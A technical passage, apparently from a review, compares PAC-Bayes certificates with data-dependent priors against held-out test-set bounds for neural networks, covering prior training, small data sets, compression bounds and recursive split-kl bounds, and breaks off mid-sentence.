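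On MNIST, giving the prior 90% of the data still leaves 6,000 examples for the certificate, so the margin stays small. However, the printed certificate of 0.026 seems too low. It implies an error of about 0.017 on the certificate images, but the test error was 0.022. If the error on the certificate images had equalled the test error at each share, the certificates would have been 0.033 at 50%, 0.030 at 75% and 0.032 at 90%. The printed figure fits the formula if $n$ is the full 60,000 instead of 6,000, the same discrepancy as in the group's earlier MNIST results. The best share for MNIST may therefore be closer to 75%.

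Half of the data is a reasonable default when the training set has a few thousand examples. A larger share can help if several thousand examples remain for the certificate and the prior is still improving, as on CIFAR-10, where 70% gave better results than 50% for every network. The best share for accuracy alone can be higher, since test errors on several data sets kept falling as the share rose to 90%, even where the certificate got worse.

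Choosing the share by comparing certificates counts as choosing among priors, but accounting for this loosens the bound only slightly. With five shares, a union bound adds $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ to the numerator. On Spambase, that raises the right-hand side by less than 0.001 when the prior gets 50% of the data and by about 0.004 when it gets 90%.

### Stopping the prior before it overfits

To keep the prior from overfitting, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues held out 5% of the prior set for validation and kept the version of the prior that had the lowest validation loss during training. The posterior still trained on the held-out data. They also computed the certificate at several stages of posterior training and kept the best stage, which required no extra data.

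With half of the data in the prior set, the two selection steps together improved the certificate on four of the six data sets:

- from 0.140 to 0.127 on Spambase
- from 0.318 to 0.291 on Bioresponse
- from 0.034 to 0.030 on MNIST
- from 0.223 to 0.221 on Electricity.

The certificate rose by 0.002 on Har and 0.001 on Mammography. The posterior's test error improved on three data sets and worsened on three. The certificate improved most on Spambase and Bioresponse, where the test error also fell.

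The improvement must come mainly from a lower empirical error, although Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues linked it to much smaller KL terms. In their results, the KL term rose on Spambase and MNIST, where the certificate improved, and fell on Har and Mammography, where it did not. With or without validation, the KL term was at most about 1.4 on every data set, while the logarithm in the same numerator was between 8 and 10, so changes in the KL term could hardly affect the certificate.

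The certificate depends on more than the accuracy of the prior's centre. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of the MNIST training set, an accurate prior always led to a good certificate, but some less accurate priors did too. The prior's standard deviation and the use of dropout had a large effect on the certificate, whatever the prior's test error.

### Dropout, mixup and a learned variance

The same study compared several ways of training the prior. Plain training, dropout and *mixup* each produce a single weight vector for the prior's centre, and the user sets the standard deviation separately. Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of pairs of examples and their labels.

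Bayes by Backprop instead learns the whole prior from data, including the standard deviations. The KL term in its objective requires another reference distribution, a "pre-prior", which is a data-free Gaussian centred on zero or on random weights. The quadratic PAC-Bayes objective can learn the whole prior in the same way. The table shows the resulting 2021 certificates.

| Training of the prior | Spambase | Bioresponse | Har | Electricity | Mammography |
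|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.132 | 0.291 | 0.036 | 0.222 | 0.022 |
| Dropout | 0.126 | 0.290 | 0.033 | 0.219 | 0.022 |
| Mixup | 0.166 | 0.299 | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.028 |
| Bayes by Backprop, pre-prior at zero | 0.120 | 0.288 | 0.031 | 0.214 | 0.022 |
| Quadratic objective, pre-prior at random weights | 0.186 | 0.309 | 0.045 | 0.247 | 0.027 |

Bayes by Backprop gave the tightest certificates or tied for the tightest, but its lead over dropout was at most 0.006. Bayes by Backprop also requires tuning the weight of its KL term. Dropout is simpler and provides most of the benefit.

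The quadratic objective did badly because it penalises movement away from the uninformed pre-prior too heavily. In its original form it led to vacuous certificates, and the values in the table come from a version with a reduced KL term. The KL term doesn't need to be at full strength when training the prior, because the prior doesn't need a guarantee of its own.

With Bayes by Backprop, a pre-prior centred at zero gave certificates at least as tight as one centred at random weights. Dziugaite and Roy found the opposite for data-free priors in 2017, but their prior appeared in the certificate, where the distance from it counts in full, whereas the pre-prior only affects training, and with a small weight. With the quadratic objective, the pre-prior centred at zero was worse on Spambase (0.243 against 0.186) and made no difference on the other four data sets.

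Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues tested how much a learned variance could help at best. They computed a hypothetical bound, not a valid certificate, by setting each weight's prior variance to the optimal value for the posterior. This lowered the bound substantially when the prior was data-free, but had little or no effect when the prior was trained on the share of data that gave the tightest ordinary certificate. This agrees with the narrow lead of Bayes by Backprop over dropout.

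Mixup made the certificates worse on all five tabular data sets but helped on images when data were scarce. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the MNIST training set to a quarter, or 15,000 images, and trained a four-layer convolutional network. The certificates were:

| Share of data for the prior | Plain | Dropout | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.110 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| 25% | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
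| 50% | 0.061 | 0.026 | 0.025 |

A prior trained with mixup on 1,500 images gave almost as tight a certificate as one trained on 7,500 images with plain training. Mixup's advantage over dropout was large when the prior got 10% of the data and nearly gone when it got 50%. A better training method can therefore partly replace prior data, which leaves more examples for the certificate.

### Larger networks

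Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tested whether the KL term grows with the number of parameters. On MNIST, the KL term divided by the number of certificate examples was 0.0002 for both a network with 16,100 parameters and one with 2.4 million, counting a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. The larger network had a better certificate, 0.029 compared with 0.071, because it was more accurate. These runs reused the settings chosen earlier for each data set, including the prior's standard deviation. That removes one possible explanation for the similar result on CIFAR-10, which is that the search had chosen the standard deviation separately for each network.

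The pattern had exceptions. On Mammography, the KL term per certificate example rose from 0.0000003 for the smallest network to 0.00009 for the largest, and on Spambase it rose sixfold. But even the largest of these values corresponds to a total KL term of about 1, which is too small to matter much. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggested that large networks might have different optimisation properties, or that their priors are so good that the posterior barely has to differ from them.

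A network can have a small KL term and still have a poor certificate. The lowest KL in the study came from a network with three units per hidden layer, trained on Bioresponse, and its certificate was 0.521. The KL was small because the posterior stayed very close to a prior that had learned almost nothing.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not changed these rules. *MAGDrop* (2025), which proposes a variant of dropout, learns the prior's centre on a separate sample, much as PBB does. Unlike PBB, it trains the posterior only on the certificate sample, so the examples used to train the prior affect the final predictor only through the prior.

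*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) identifies a case in which splitting the data doesn't change the predictor. The method computes a Gibbs posterior from the first part of the data and uses it as the prior for the second part. Each stage multiplies the density by an exponential factor that favours low empirical risk. If every example has the same weight in both stages, the final posterior is the one that a single stage would produce from all the data. The bound from the second stage can still be tighter than the single-stage bound. For neural networks this result is only a guide, because exact Gibbs posteriors are intractable.

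For methods with more than two stages, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* describes a split that reserves half the data for the last stage, a quarter for the one before, and so on. As with an even split between two stages, the reasoning is that a little data is enough to improve a poor early prior, while the final bound needs many examples.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the split. *Certifying Deep Network Risks and Individual Predictions with PAC-Bayes Loss* (2025) concentrates the prior near weights that standard training favours and reports certificates typically within three percentage points of the test error. Its theoretical analysis relies on neural tangent kernel assumptions, an idealised description of training in very wide networks. In *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor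 (2026) kept the prior data-free and optimised the bound directly on the error rate instead of a surrogate loss. For CIFAR-10 networks, they presented the first error-rate certificates that do not use a data-dependent prior.

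## Does the certificate say more than a held-out test set?

Published experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that the certificate usually provides no more information than a held-out test set. When the learned prior is good, the posterior stays close to it and the KL term is near zero. The certificate is then in effect a test-set bound on the prior, with the examples used to compute the certificate serving as the test set. Standard test-set bounds are tighter on the same examples. In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues still judged the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks to be significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train-test split. The case for PAC-Bayes is stronger when data are scarce, because holding out examples then makes the predictor worse.

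### The certificate when the KL term is zero

A test-set bound needs a predictor that was fixed before anyone looked at the test examples. If it has an error rate of $q$ on $n$ of them, the Chernoff test-set bound limits its risk $p$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \le \frac1n \log\frac1\delta.$$

If the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound has the same form as the test-set bound, but with $\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)$ on the right. The extra $\log(2\sqrt n)$ makes it looser.

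For the zero-one loss there is an even tighter test-set bound. The number of errors $k$ then follows a binomial distribution, so we can look for the largest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$\sup\Big\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

This is the binomial tail bound, and the Chernoff bound is a simpler relaxation of it.

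The second column of the table uses figures from the best MNIST certificate of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, an error of 0.0127 on 30,000 certificate examples, with $\delta = 0.025$. The third column is for a very small sample, with $\delta = 0.1$.

| Bound | 381 errors in 30,000 | 1 error in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes-kl with a KL term of zero | 0.0157 | 0.35 |
| Chernoff | 0.0145 | 0.24 |
| Binomial tail | 0.0140 | 0.20 |

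The differences are large on the small sample. On the large sample they are too small to matter much in practice, but they all favour the test-set bounds.

PAC-Bayes can give a tighter bound only if training on the certificate examples improves the posterior enough to make up the difference. To match the Chernoff bound of 0.0145 with no increase in the KL term, the posterior would need an error of about 0.0116 on the certificate set, or 349 errors instead of 381. With a KL term of 10, it would need an error of about 0.0104.

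The test-set bound also has practical advantages. It applies to a single ordinary network, which most people want to use, whereas the certificate covers only the randomised predictor. It takes one pass over the certificate images, while the certificate takes 150,000. It also allows model selection on the same examples, with the usual union bound correction.

### What the posterior gained in published experiments

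On MNIST, the randomised predictor trained with the quadratic objective showed no measurable gain over the network at the prior's centre. Both had a test error of 0.0202 with the fully connected architecture and 0.0104 with the convolutional one. This comparison slightly disadvantages the posterior, because the noise in its weights can cause errors. But the network at the posterior's centre, which does not have this noise, only reduced the error from 0.0202 to 0.0186 in the fully connected case, and did not reduce it at all in the convolutional one.

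There was more to gain on CIFAR-10. The next table compares the tightest certificate for each network and split with a Chernoff bound on the network at the prior's centre. The classic objective produced all of these certificates. The prior's error on the certificate images is not published, so the Chernoff bounds assume that it equals the error on the test images. They use $\delta = 0.035$ to match the certificates' overall confidence.

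| Layers | Share of data for the prior | Prior's test error | Chernoff bound on the prior | Tightest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0.2518 | 0.259 | 0.2901 |
| 9 | 70% | 0.2169 | 0.226 | 0.2377 |
| 13 | 50% | 0.1914 | 0.198 | 0.2127 |
| 13 | 70% | 0.1587 | 0.167 | 0.1758 |
| 15 | 50% | 0.1688 | 0.175 | 0.1954 |
| 15 | 70% | 0.1490 | 0.157 | 0.1667 |

The Chernoff bound is lower than the certificate in every row, by 0.009 to 0.031. The certificate images may have been a little harder than the test images. In the last row, the posterior's empirical error was 0.1548. If the prior's error on the certificate images was also that high, the Chernoff bound would rise to 0.163, which is still below the certificate. The Chernoff bound also stays lower in the other rows after the same substitution.

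Posterior training improved accuracy when the objective allowed the posterior to move away from the prior. For the 9-layer network with half of the data in the prior set, the lambda objective cut the test error from 0.2518 to 0.2307. But the certificate was 0.3730, far above what a test-set bound would have given for the less accurate prior. The classic objective gave the tightest certificate but left the test error at 0.2537, slightly worse than the prior's. In these experiments, no objective produced both a tight certificate and a posterior that had learned something from the certificate images.

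Picard-Weibel and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 for fourteen results from the two 2021 papers by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. They compared each PAC-Bayes certificate with the bound someone would get by training only on the prior set and using the rest as a test set. The test bound was tighter in thirteen of the fourteen cases. They also blamed the prior's small variance, which a tight certificate needs but which keeps the posterior close to the prior. They concluded that PAC-Bayes in such experiments is "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

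This limitation does not apply to all PAC-Bayes bounds. In their two-predictor example, a test-set bound on the prior cannot be below the prior's average error of 0.25, but the posterior shifts to the perfect predictor and gets a certificate of 0.062. This works because the prior is spread out and already gives the perfect predictor a probability of one half.

A simpler argument shows what happens without that spread. Suppose the loss changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two weight vectors, and a test-set bound with margin $B$ holds for one fixed network $w_0$. The risk of any other network $w$ is then at most

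$$\hat L_S(w) + B + 2K\|w-w_0\|.$$

The empirical risk of $w$ can be at most $K\|w-w_0\|$ lower than that of $w_0$. The bound for $w$ is therefore at least $\hat L_S(w_0) + B + K\|w-w_0\|$, which is never better than the original test-set bound on $w_0$. A learned prior with a very small variance is close to this case, although its KL term does not depend on any such assumption about the loss.

### Very small data sets

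Holding out a test set reduces a model's accuracy only slightly when there are tens of thousands of examples, but can reduce it a lot when there are thirty. A bound that allows training on all the data should therefore be most useful when data is scarce. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with a theorem and an experiment in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*

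Their theorem concerns a general form of the PAC-Bayes bound that covers most of the well-known ones. In place of the binary kl it allows any convex function $\Delta$ of the empirical risk and the risk, with a correction term that depends on $\Delta$ and the number of examples. One might hope that a clever choice of $\Delta$ would give a much tighter bound. Foong and colleagues showed that there is a limit. Any such $\Delta$ is at most the binary kl plus some constant, and its correction term, divided by $n$, is at least that same constant. The constants cancel, so the result can't be tighter than

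$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(Q)\,\|\,p\big) \le \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0)+\log\frac1\delta\right].$$

This is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without the $\log(2\sqrt n)$. John Langford asked in 2002 whether the logarithm could be removed, and as of 2021 nobody had proved that the bound is valid for every problem without it. Even if it is valid, when the posterior equals the prior it reduces only to the Chernoff bound, which is strictly looser than the binomial tail bound. A PAC-Bayes bound of this general form can therefore match the binomial tail bound only if the choice of posterior makes up the difference.

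Foong and colleagues tested how tight each kind of bound could be under ideal conditions. They generated simple classification tasks in which each input is a single number and the label depends on whether a random smooth function is above or below a threshold. Each task had about 30 to 60 examples. They trained a neural network on 80,000 such tasks to take a data set and output a predictor with the lowest possible bound. For PAC-Bayes, the network produced a prior from part of the examples and a posterior from all of them. For the test-set bounds, it produced a predictor from the training part alone. The share of examples used for the prior, or for training, ranged from 0 to 80%.

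On 1,024 new tasks, the best PAC-Bayes bounds used 40% of the examples for the prior and were slightly tighter than any Chernoff bound. The tightest bound overall was a binomial tail bound on a predictor trained on 40% of the examples and tested on the other 60%. However, that predictor's actual risk was roughly twice that of the PAC-Bayes predictor that used 40% of the examples for its prior.

The results are less encouraging for an ordinary user of PAC-Bayes than they first look, because the PAC-Bayes bounds that beat the Chernoff bound had parameters tuned on thousands of similar tasks, which are not normally available. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound has no such parameters and was the loosest. Foong and colleagues acknowledged that one-dimensional problems with Gaussian priors and posteriors may not be representative of real data, but they cited earlier work consistent with their results. Langford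 had found test-set bounds to be tighter on data sets of about 145 examples, and Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues had stated in their 2021 paper on the role of data that a test set would give tighter bounds.

### Real data sets with most of the data removed

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used four of the tabular data sets from their earlier comparison of priors, with between 3,751 and 11,183 examples in total, and removed up to 98% of the examples at random to simulate scarcity. They trained an ordinary network on 90% of the remaining examples and tested it on the other 10%, using both Chernoff and binomial tail bounds. For the self-certified network, they trained the prior on between 50% and 80% of the remaining examples and the posterior on all of them. Both approaches used the same architecture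 and an overall confidence of 96.5%, and they ran each experiment five times.

On the larger samples, the test-set bounds and PAC-Bayes certificates were similar. When at least 75% of the data was removed, the PAC-Bayes certificates were clearly tighter. In the most extreme cases, on Spambase and Bioresponse, the test-set bounds were between 0.7 and 0.8, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 0.2 on Spambase and 0.5 on Bioresponse. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues concluded that their method had achieved self-certified learning for small data sets. They attributed their disagreement with Foong and colleagues to their own use of real data and to different training methods, above all that they minimised a PAC-Bayes bound on each data set instead of learning from many related tasks.

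The size of the test set is a more likely explanation. Foong and colleagues varied the share of data held out for testing and found that 60% was best. Here that share was fixed at 10%, while the PAC-Bayes certificate was computed on 20% to 50% of the data. A tenth of the full Spambase set is 460 examples, on which an error rate of 0.10 gives a Chernoff bound of 0.140. The same error rate on half of the set gives 0.117. With 98% of Spambase removed, 92 examples remain, about nine of them in the test set. Even with no errors on nine examples, the upper bound is 0.31, so a test-set bound could not be tight. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported similar results with 20% held out, but 20% of 92 is still only 18 examples, and the experiment does not show what a larger test set would have achieved.

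The certificate below 0.2 also deserves some caution. If half of the 92 examples go to the prior, 46 are left for the certificate. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is then at least 0.128, even with no errors and a KL term of zero. It stays below 0.2 only if the posterior makes at most one error on the 46 examples. This is possible because the posterior is trained on them, but in the group's other 2021 experiments, a prior trained on half of the *full* training set still had a test error of 0.065. Several of the group's MNIST certificates fit the formula only if $n$ is the size of the whole training set, and the same mistake here would have a much larger effect. The share of data for the prior was also chosen by comparing certificates, and the paper mentions no union bound for this. With 46 examples, a union bound over four shares would add 0.03 to the right-hand side, and this term becomes negligible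 only on large data sets.

The experiment does support the more modest claim that a self-certified network gets a lower certificate when it trains on all the data than when 10% is held out for a test set. The improvement was largest on the smallest samples. The ordinary and randomised networks had comparable test errors, so the guarantee did not require a much worse predictor. Someone who computes a test-set bound can retrain on all the data afterwards, and the new network will probably be better, but the guarantee applies only to the old one.

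More recently, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, used PAC-Bayes bounds to certify language models that decide whether another model's answers are safe. They argued that holding out data for a validation bound can be a disadvantage when labelled safety examples are scarce. Their certificates needed no held-out data and were non-vacuous, and often tight, across five models and four benchmarks. Their priors favour models with short descriptions, so the results are evidence for PAC-Bayes bounds in general, not for the data split used in PBB.

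### Certifying a network and explaining why it generalises

The comparison so far has been about which method gives the tighter bound. That and the amount of computation are most of what matters to someone who has to guarantee the error rate of one particular network. But many researchers study generalisation bounds to understand why networks with millions of weights do well on new data when they could just as easily memorise their training data. A test-set bound doesn't help explain this, because it depends only on the number of errors and the number of test examples. It would be the same for a neural network, a decision tree or a lookup table with the same test score.

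Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, argued that bounds with data-dependent priors are not much better than a held-out test set at explaining generalization. Such a bound only constrains the step from the prior to the posterior. If nearly all of the learning happens while the prior is trained, the bound does not account for that learning.

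Their own method searches for a posterior in a small random subspace around the prior's centre and measures the KL term by the number of bits needed to describe the result. The size of the subspace can adapt to the problem. With a learned prior, the search tended to choose a very small subspace, even for data that need a larger one when training starts from random weights, and the KL term fell almost to zero. The bound was then essentially Hoeffding's inequality applied to a validation set, plus a small term for choosing the size of the subspace. For a network with 10 million weights, 25,000 certificate examples and 95% confidence, their formula adds 0.025 to the validation error, compared with 0.008 for plain Hoeffding.

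Lotfi and colleagues then computed the plain Hoeffding bound for priors trained on part of CIFAR-10, without training a posterior. It matched or beat the data-dependent bounds in earlier papers. They argued that a PAC-Bayes bound no tighter than this shows only that the network generalises because its prior already had a low validation error, which is "no explanation for generalization at all". They made the same point in terms of compression. A bound with a data-free prior corresponds to a lossless compression of the training labels, but this no longer holds when the prior is learned, because the bound leaves out the bits needed to describe the prior.

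They therefore preferred data-free priors for explaining generalisation, despite the looser bounds. Their prior favours networks that can be compressed, and the resulting bounds differ between cases that a theory should distinguish. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network was more compressible than a fully connected one with the same number of weights. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage, and shuffling the labels made the bound vacuous for both networks. Validation error would also get worse in each of these cases, but it would not relate the change to any property of the network. They acknowledged that their bounds favour smaller models, although larger ones often generalise better, and that compressibility implies generalisation but not necessarily the reverse.

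Picard-Weibel and colleagues extended the criticism to PAC-Bayes as a whole. They had proved that the best certificate depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. Two data sets with the same distribution of empirical risk therefore give the same best certificate, even if one has real labels and the other random ones. A bound can be tighter on the real labels only if the prior already favours networks that do well on them. With a learned prior, this preference comes from ordinary training, and the bound does not explain why that training succeeds. In their words, PAC-Bayes then "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight".

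They also calculated how much a prior has to know. To reach a certificate of 1.5% with 60,000 examples and $\delta = 0.035$, one standard PAC-Bayes bound requires the prior to give a probability of at least $5.3 \times 10^{-12}$ to predictors with a training error below 1.65%. This looks like a weak requirement, but a model that guesses every MNIST digit at random meets that error level with a probability below $10^{-50{,}000}$. A prior that could sort the digits perfectly into 20 groups, and only had to guess which digit each group contained, would succeed with a probability of $1.9 \times 10^{-20}$, which is still far too low. (The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is tighter and would require somewhat less.)

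The same reasoning may explain why the KL term did not grow with the size of the network in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Larger networks had better priors, so moving the posterior away from the prior reduced the error less, and the increase in the KL term outweighed that reduction sooner. But this explanation assumes that larger networks learn better priors, which is what a theory of generalisation should explain.

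Picard-Weibel and colleagues were not fully convinced by the compression bounds either. They agreed that the bounds rest on a real insight, but credited it to compression rather than PAC-Bayes. This seems too strict, because the PAC-Bayes bound turns a network's compressibility into a limit on its error rate. Without a theorem of that kind, the idea that compressible networks generalize well would only be a plausible guess.

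A certificate with a learned prior can still provide information about training that a test set cannot. In some of their 2021 experiments, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues left the trained network unchanged instead of pulling the posterior towards the prior. The bound then depended on how well the first part of the data predicted the final weights, although the certificate of about 0.11 on MNIST was much looser than a test-set bound would have been. With differentially private priors, which Dziugaite and Roy introduced in 2018, the bound also covers the training of the prior. Both approaches give up tightness to explain more about training. Recursive bounds try to avoid this tradeoff by also counting the examples used for the prior towards the certificate.

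## Can data spent on the prior also be used to certify?

Several methods let the same examples train a prior and count towards the certificate, but this helps mainly when data are scarce. Suppose a network has an error of 0.10 on the certificate set and a KL term of zero, with $\delta = 0.025$. If half of 60,000 examples are used only to train the prior, the certificate is 0.108. If all 60,000 could count towards the certificate, it would be 0.106. With 1,000 examples, the two certificates are 0.160 and 0.142.

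A single split also discards the prior set's information about how good the prior is. The bound treats a prior trained on 30,000 examples the same as one trained on 100. If someone updates the prior several times, the bound can use only the examples that come after the last update. Priors that depend on the full sample through differential privacy or a Gibbs distribution avoid the split but add a term to the bound. The PAC-Bayes methods below need no such term, because each bound measures distance from a prior that is independent of the examples used in that bound.

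### Many models, each tested on the rest of the data

Thiemann and colleagues learned the models from data and left the prior alone. They trained $M$ models, each on $r$ examples picked without looking at their values, and tested each model on the other $n-r$. The prior is a fixed distribution over the $M$ models, usually uniform, and the posterior is a set of weights on them. Write $\hat L_{\text{val}}(Q)$ for the weighted average of the models' errors on their own test examples. In its kl form, the bound is

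$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_{\text{val}}(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0)+\log\frac{2\sqrt{n-r}}{\delta}}{n-r}.$$

Maurer's proof carries over because every model has $n-r$ examples that it did not train on. The test sets may overlap, so the same example can be used to train some models and test others. With a uniform prior over the $M$ models, the KL term is at most $\log M$.

Ordinary $k$-fold cross-validation is a special case in which each of $k$ models trains on all folds but one. The bound is then loose because its denominator is the size of a single fold. With 2,000 examples, five folds, an average error of 0.10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the certificate can be as high as 0.172. Training many models on few examples each gives a tighter certificate. On the Waveform data, Thiemann and colleagues trained up to 2,000 SVMs on 41 examples each. The KL term is then at most 7.6 and the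 denominator is 1,959, so an average error of 0.10 gives a certificate of at most 0.141.

In the 2016 experiments on eight data sets, with 150 to 2,000 training examples, a weighted vote of such small SVMs was about as accurate as one SVM tuned by cross-validation and trained on all the data, and it was much faster to train. The approach requires models that are useful after a few dozen examples, so it doesn't suit image classifiers trained from scratch.

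### Two halves that swap roles

Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj (2019), in *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality*, used each half of the data as the prior set for the other half. One prior, $Q^0_{\text{a}}$, comes from the first $m$ examples and the other, $Q^0_{\text{b}}$, from the remaining $n-m$. The posterior trains on everything, and the empirical risk is an average over the full sample:

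$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_S(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_{\text{a}}) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_{\text{b}}) + \log\frac{4\sqrt{m(n-m)}}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The idea is to apply the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to each half, with the prior from the other half, and add the results. (If each of the two bounds may fail with probability $\delta/2$, the logarithm comes out slightly larger, at $\log(16\sqrt{m(n-m)}/\delta^2)$.)

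Every example now helps certify, so the denominator is $n$ again, but the numerator contains two KL terms. With equal halves, the KL part of the bound is exactly the average of the KL parts of two single-split bounds. If the two priors are equally good, the certificate is therefore about the same as with one split.

Mhammedi and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of the KL term. In the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, this term adds roughly $\sqrt{2q\,\mathrm{KL}/n}$ to the certificate, where $q$ is the empirical risk, so it is larger when the error is high. Their "un-expected Bernstein" bound compares the posterior with a reference predictor trained on the other half of the data. It replaces $q$ with the share of examples that one of the two gets right and the other gets wrong, which can be close to zero even when both make many errors. A separate term with no KL divergence accounts for the reference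 predictor's errors.

They tested the bounds with logistic regression and Gaussian noise on the weights. The table gives their 2019 certificates, with $\delta = 0.05$.

| Data set | Training examples | PAC-Bayes-kl, data-free prior | PAC-Bayes-kl, swapped halves | Un-expected Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman | 244 | 0.411 | 0.459 | 0.520 |
| Breast cancer | 560 | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.185 |
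| Tic-tac-toe | 766 | 0.216 | 0.152 | 0.190 |
| Banknote | 1,098 | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Chess endgames | 2,556 | 0.165 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Spambase | 3,680 | 0.312 | 0.284 | 0.293 |
| Mushroom | 6,500 | 0.055 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Adult | 24,130 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.195 |

The learned priors tightened the PAC-Bayes-kl certificate on six of the eight data sets and loosened it on the two smallest. The new bound was tighter than the data-free certificate on the same six. But when the PAC-Bayes-kl bound also used learned priors, it was tighter than the new bound on every data set except Adult. Wu and Seldin (2022), in *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables*, made a similar comparison and found the bounds about equally tight. They suggested that a learned prior makes the KL term so small that it leaves little room for improvement.

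### Recursive PAC-Bayes

An *excess loss* is the difference between the losses of two predictors. Mhammedi and colleagues measured it against a single reference predictor, whose own risk they could bound only with data it had not been trained on. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures it against the prior instead, which removes this restriction.

Split the data into $S_1$ and $S_2$. Start from a data-free prior $Q^0$, train a distribution $Q_1$ on $S_1$, and use $Q_1$ as the prior for the final posterior $Q_2$. For any number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

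$$L(Q_2) = \big[L(Q_2) - \gamma L(Q_1)\big] + \gamma L(Q_1).$$

The bracket is the excess over a scaled copy of the prior's risk. Since $Q_1$ depends only on $S_1$, it is a valid prior for bounding the bracket on $S_2$. $Q_1$ is also a posterior with respect to $Q^0$, and a posterior may depend on the data used to bound its risk. The last term can therefore be bounded on all $n$ examples, including those in $S_1$ that were used to build the prior.

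With $T$ chunks of data the step repeats. Each $Q_t$ trains on chunk $t$, with $Q_{t-1}$ as its prior. If $E_t$ is an upper limit on the excess of $Q_t$ over $\gamma L(Q_{t-1})$, the certificates follow from

$$B_t = E_t + \gamma B_{t-1}.$$

The first certificate, $B_1$, is an ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound on the full sample. For later steps, $E_t$ uses chunks $t$ to $T$, so the last chunk is used in every step and the first chunk only in the first step. Each of the $T$ bounds is computed with confidence parameter $\delta/T$.

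The user must choose $\gamma$ for step $t$ without looking at chunk $t$ or any later chunk, or else try a list of values and take a union bound over them. Wu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to one half throughout. A step lowers the certificate only if $E_t$ is below $(1-\gamma)B_{t-1}$. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the earlier bounds and gives the ordinary split bound with $Q_{t-1}$ as the prior.

### Losses with several values

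To estimate the excess, Wu and colleagues drew one network from the previous distribution for every example and compared its prediction with that of a network from the new one. With zero-one loss, the difference $\ell - \gamma\ell'$ has four possible values:

- 0 if both networks are right
- $1-\gamma$ if both are wrong
- 1 if only the new network is wrong
- $-\gamma$ if only the old one is wrong.

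If the two networks mostly fail on the same examples, the differences between their losses vary much less than the losses themselves, so the average difference is easier to estimate. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound cannot use this advantage because it depends only on the average. After rescaling, it must also cover a loss that takes only the values 0 and 1, which is the most variable loss with that average. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* describes such bounds as "blind" to the variance.

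The *split-kl inequality* solves this by cutting the loss into coin flips. Let the possible values be $b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_K$, and let $Z_j$ be 1 if the loss $Z$ is at least $b_j$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$Z = b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^K (b_j - b_{j-1})\,Z_j.$$

Every $Z_j$ is a zero-one variable, for which the binary kl is tight. Bounding each one separately and adding up gives, for all $Q$ at once,

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le b_0 + \sum_{j=1}^K (b_j-b_{j-1})\;\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat q_j\,\Big|\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0)+\log\frac{2K\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}\right),$$

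where $\hat q_j$ is the observed frequency of $Z_j = 1$ under $Q$. The extra $K$ in the logarithm pays for the $K$ separate bounds. Wu and Seldin had introduced the inequality in 2022 for losses with three values, and the 2024 paper extended it to any finite number.

For example, suppose we compare two fixed predictors, so that there is no KL term, on 10,000 examples. Only the first fails on 1% of the examples, and only the second fails on another 1%, so with $\gamma = 1$ the average excess loss is zero. With $\delta = 0.05$, the plain kl bound on the rescaled loss limits the true excess loss to 0.024, while the split-kl bound limits it to 0.005.

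### A two-step example

In one of their MNIST experiments, Wu and colleagues used two chunks of 30,000 images each and $\gamma = 1/2$. The first chunk produced $Q_1$, with a test error of 0.254. Its KL divergence from the data-free prior was about 1,440, or 0.024 per image over all 60,000. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound gave $B_1 = 0.370$.

The second chunk produced $Q_2$, with a test error of 0.139 and a KL term of about 720 from $Q_1$. The average excess on the second chunk was 0.013, and the split-kl bound limited the true excess to $E_2 = 0.136$. The margin is wide because the KL term enters three times, once for each coin flip, with a weight of one half each time. The certificate is

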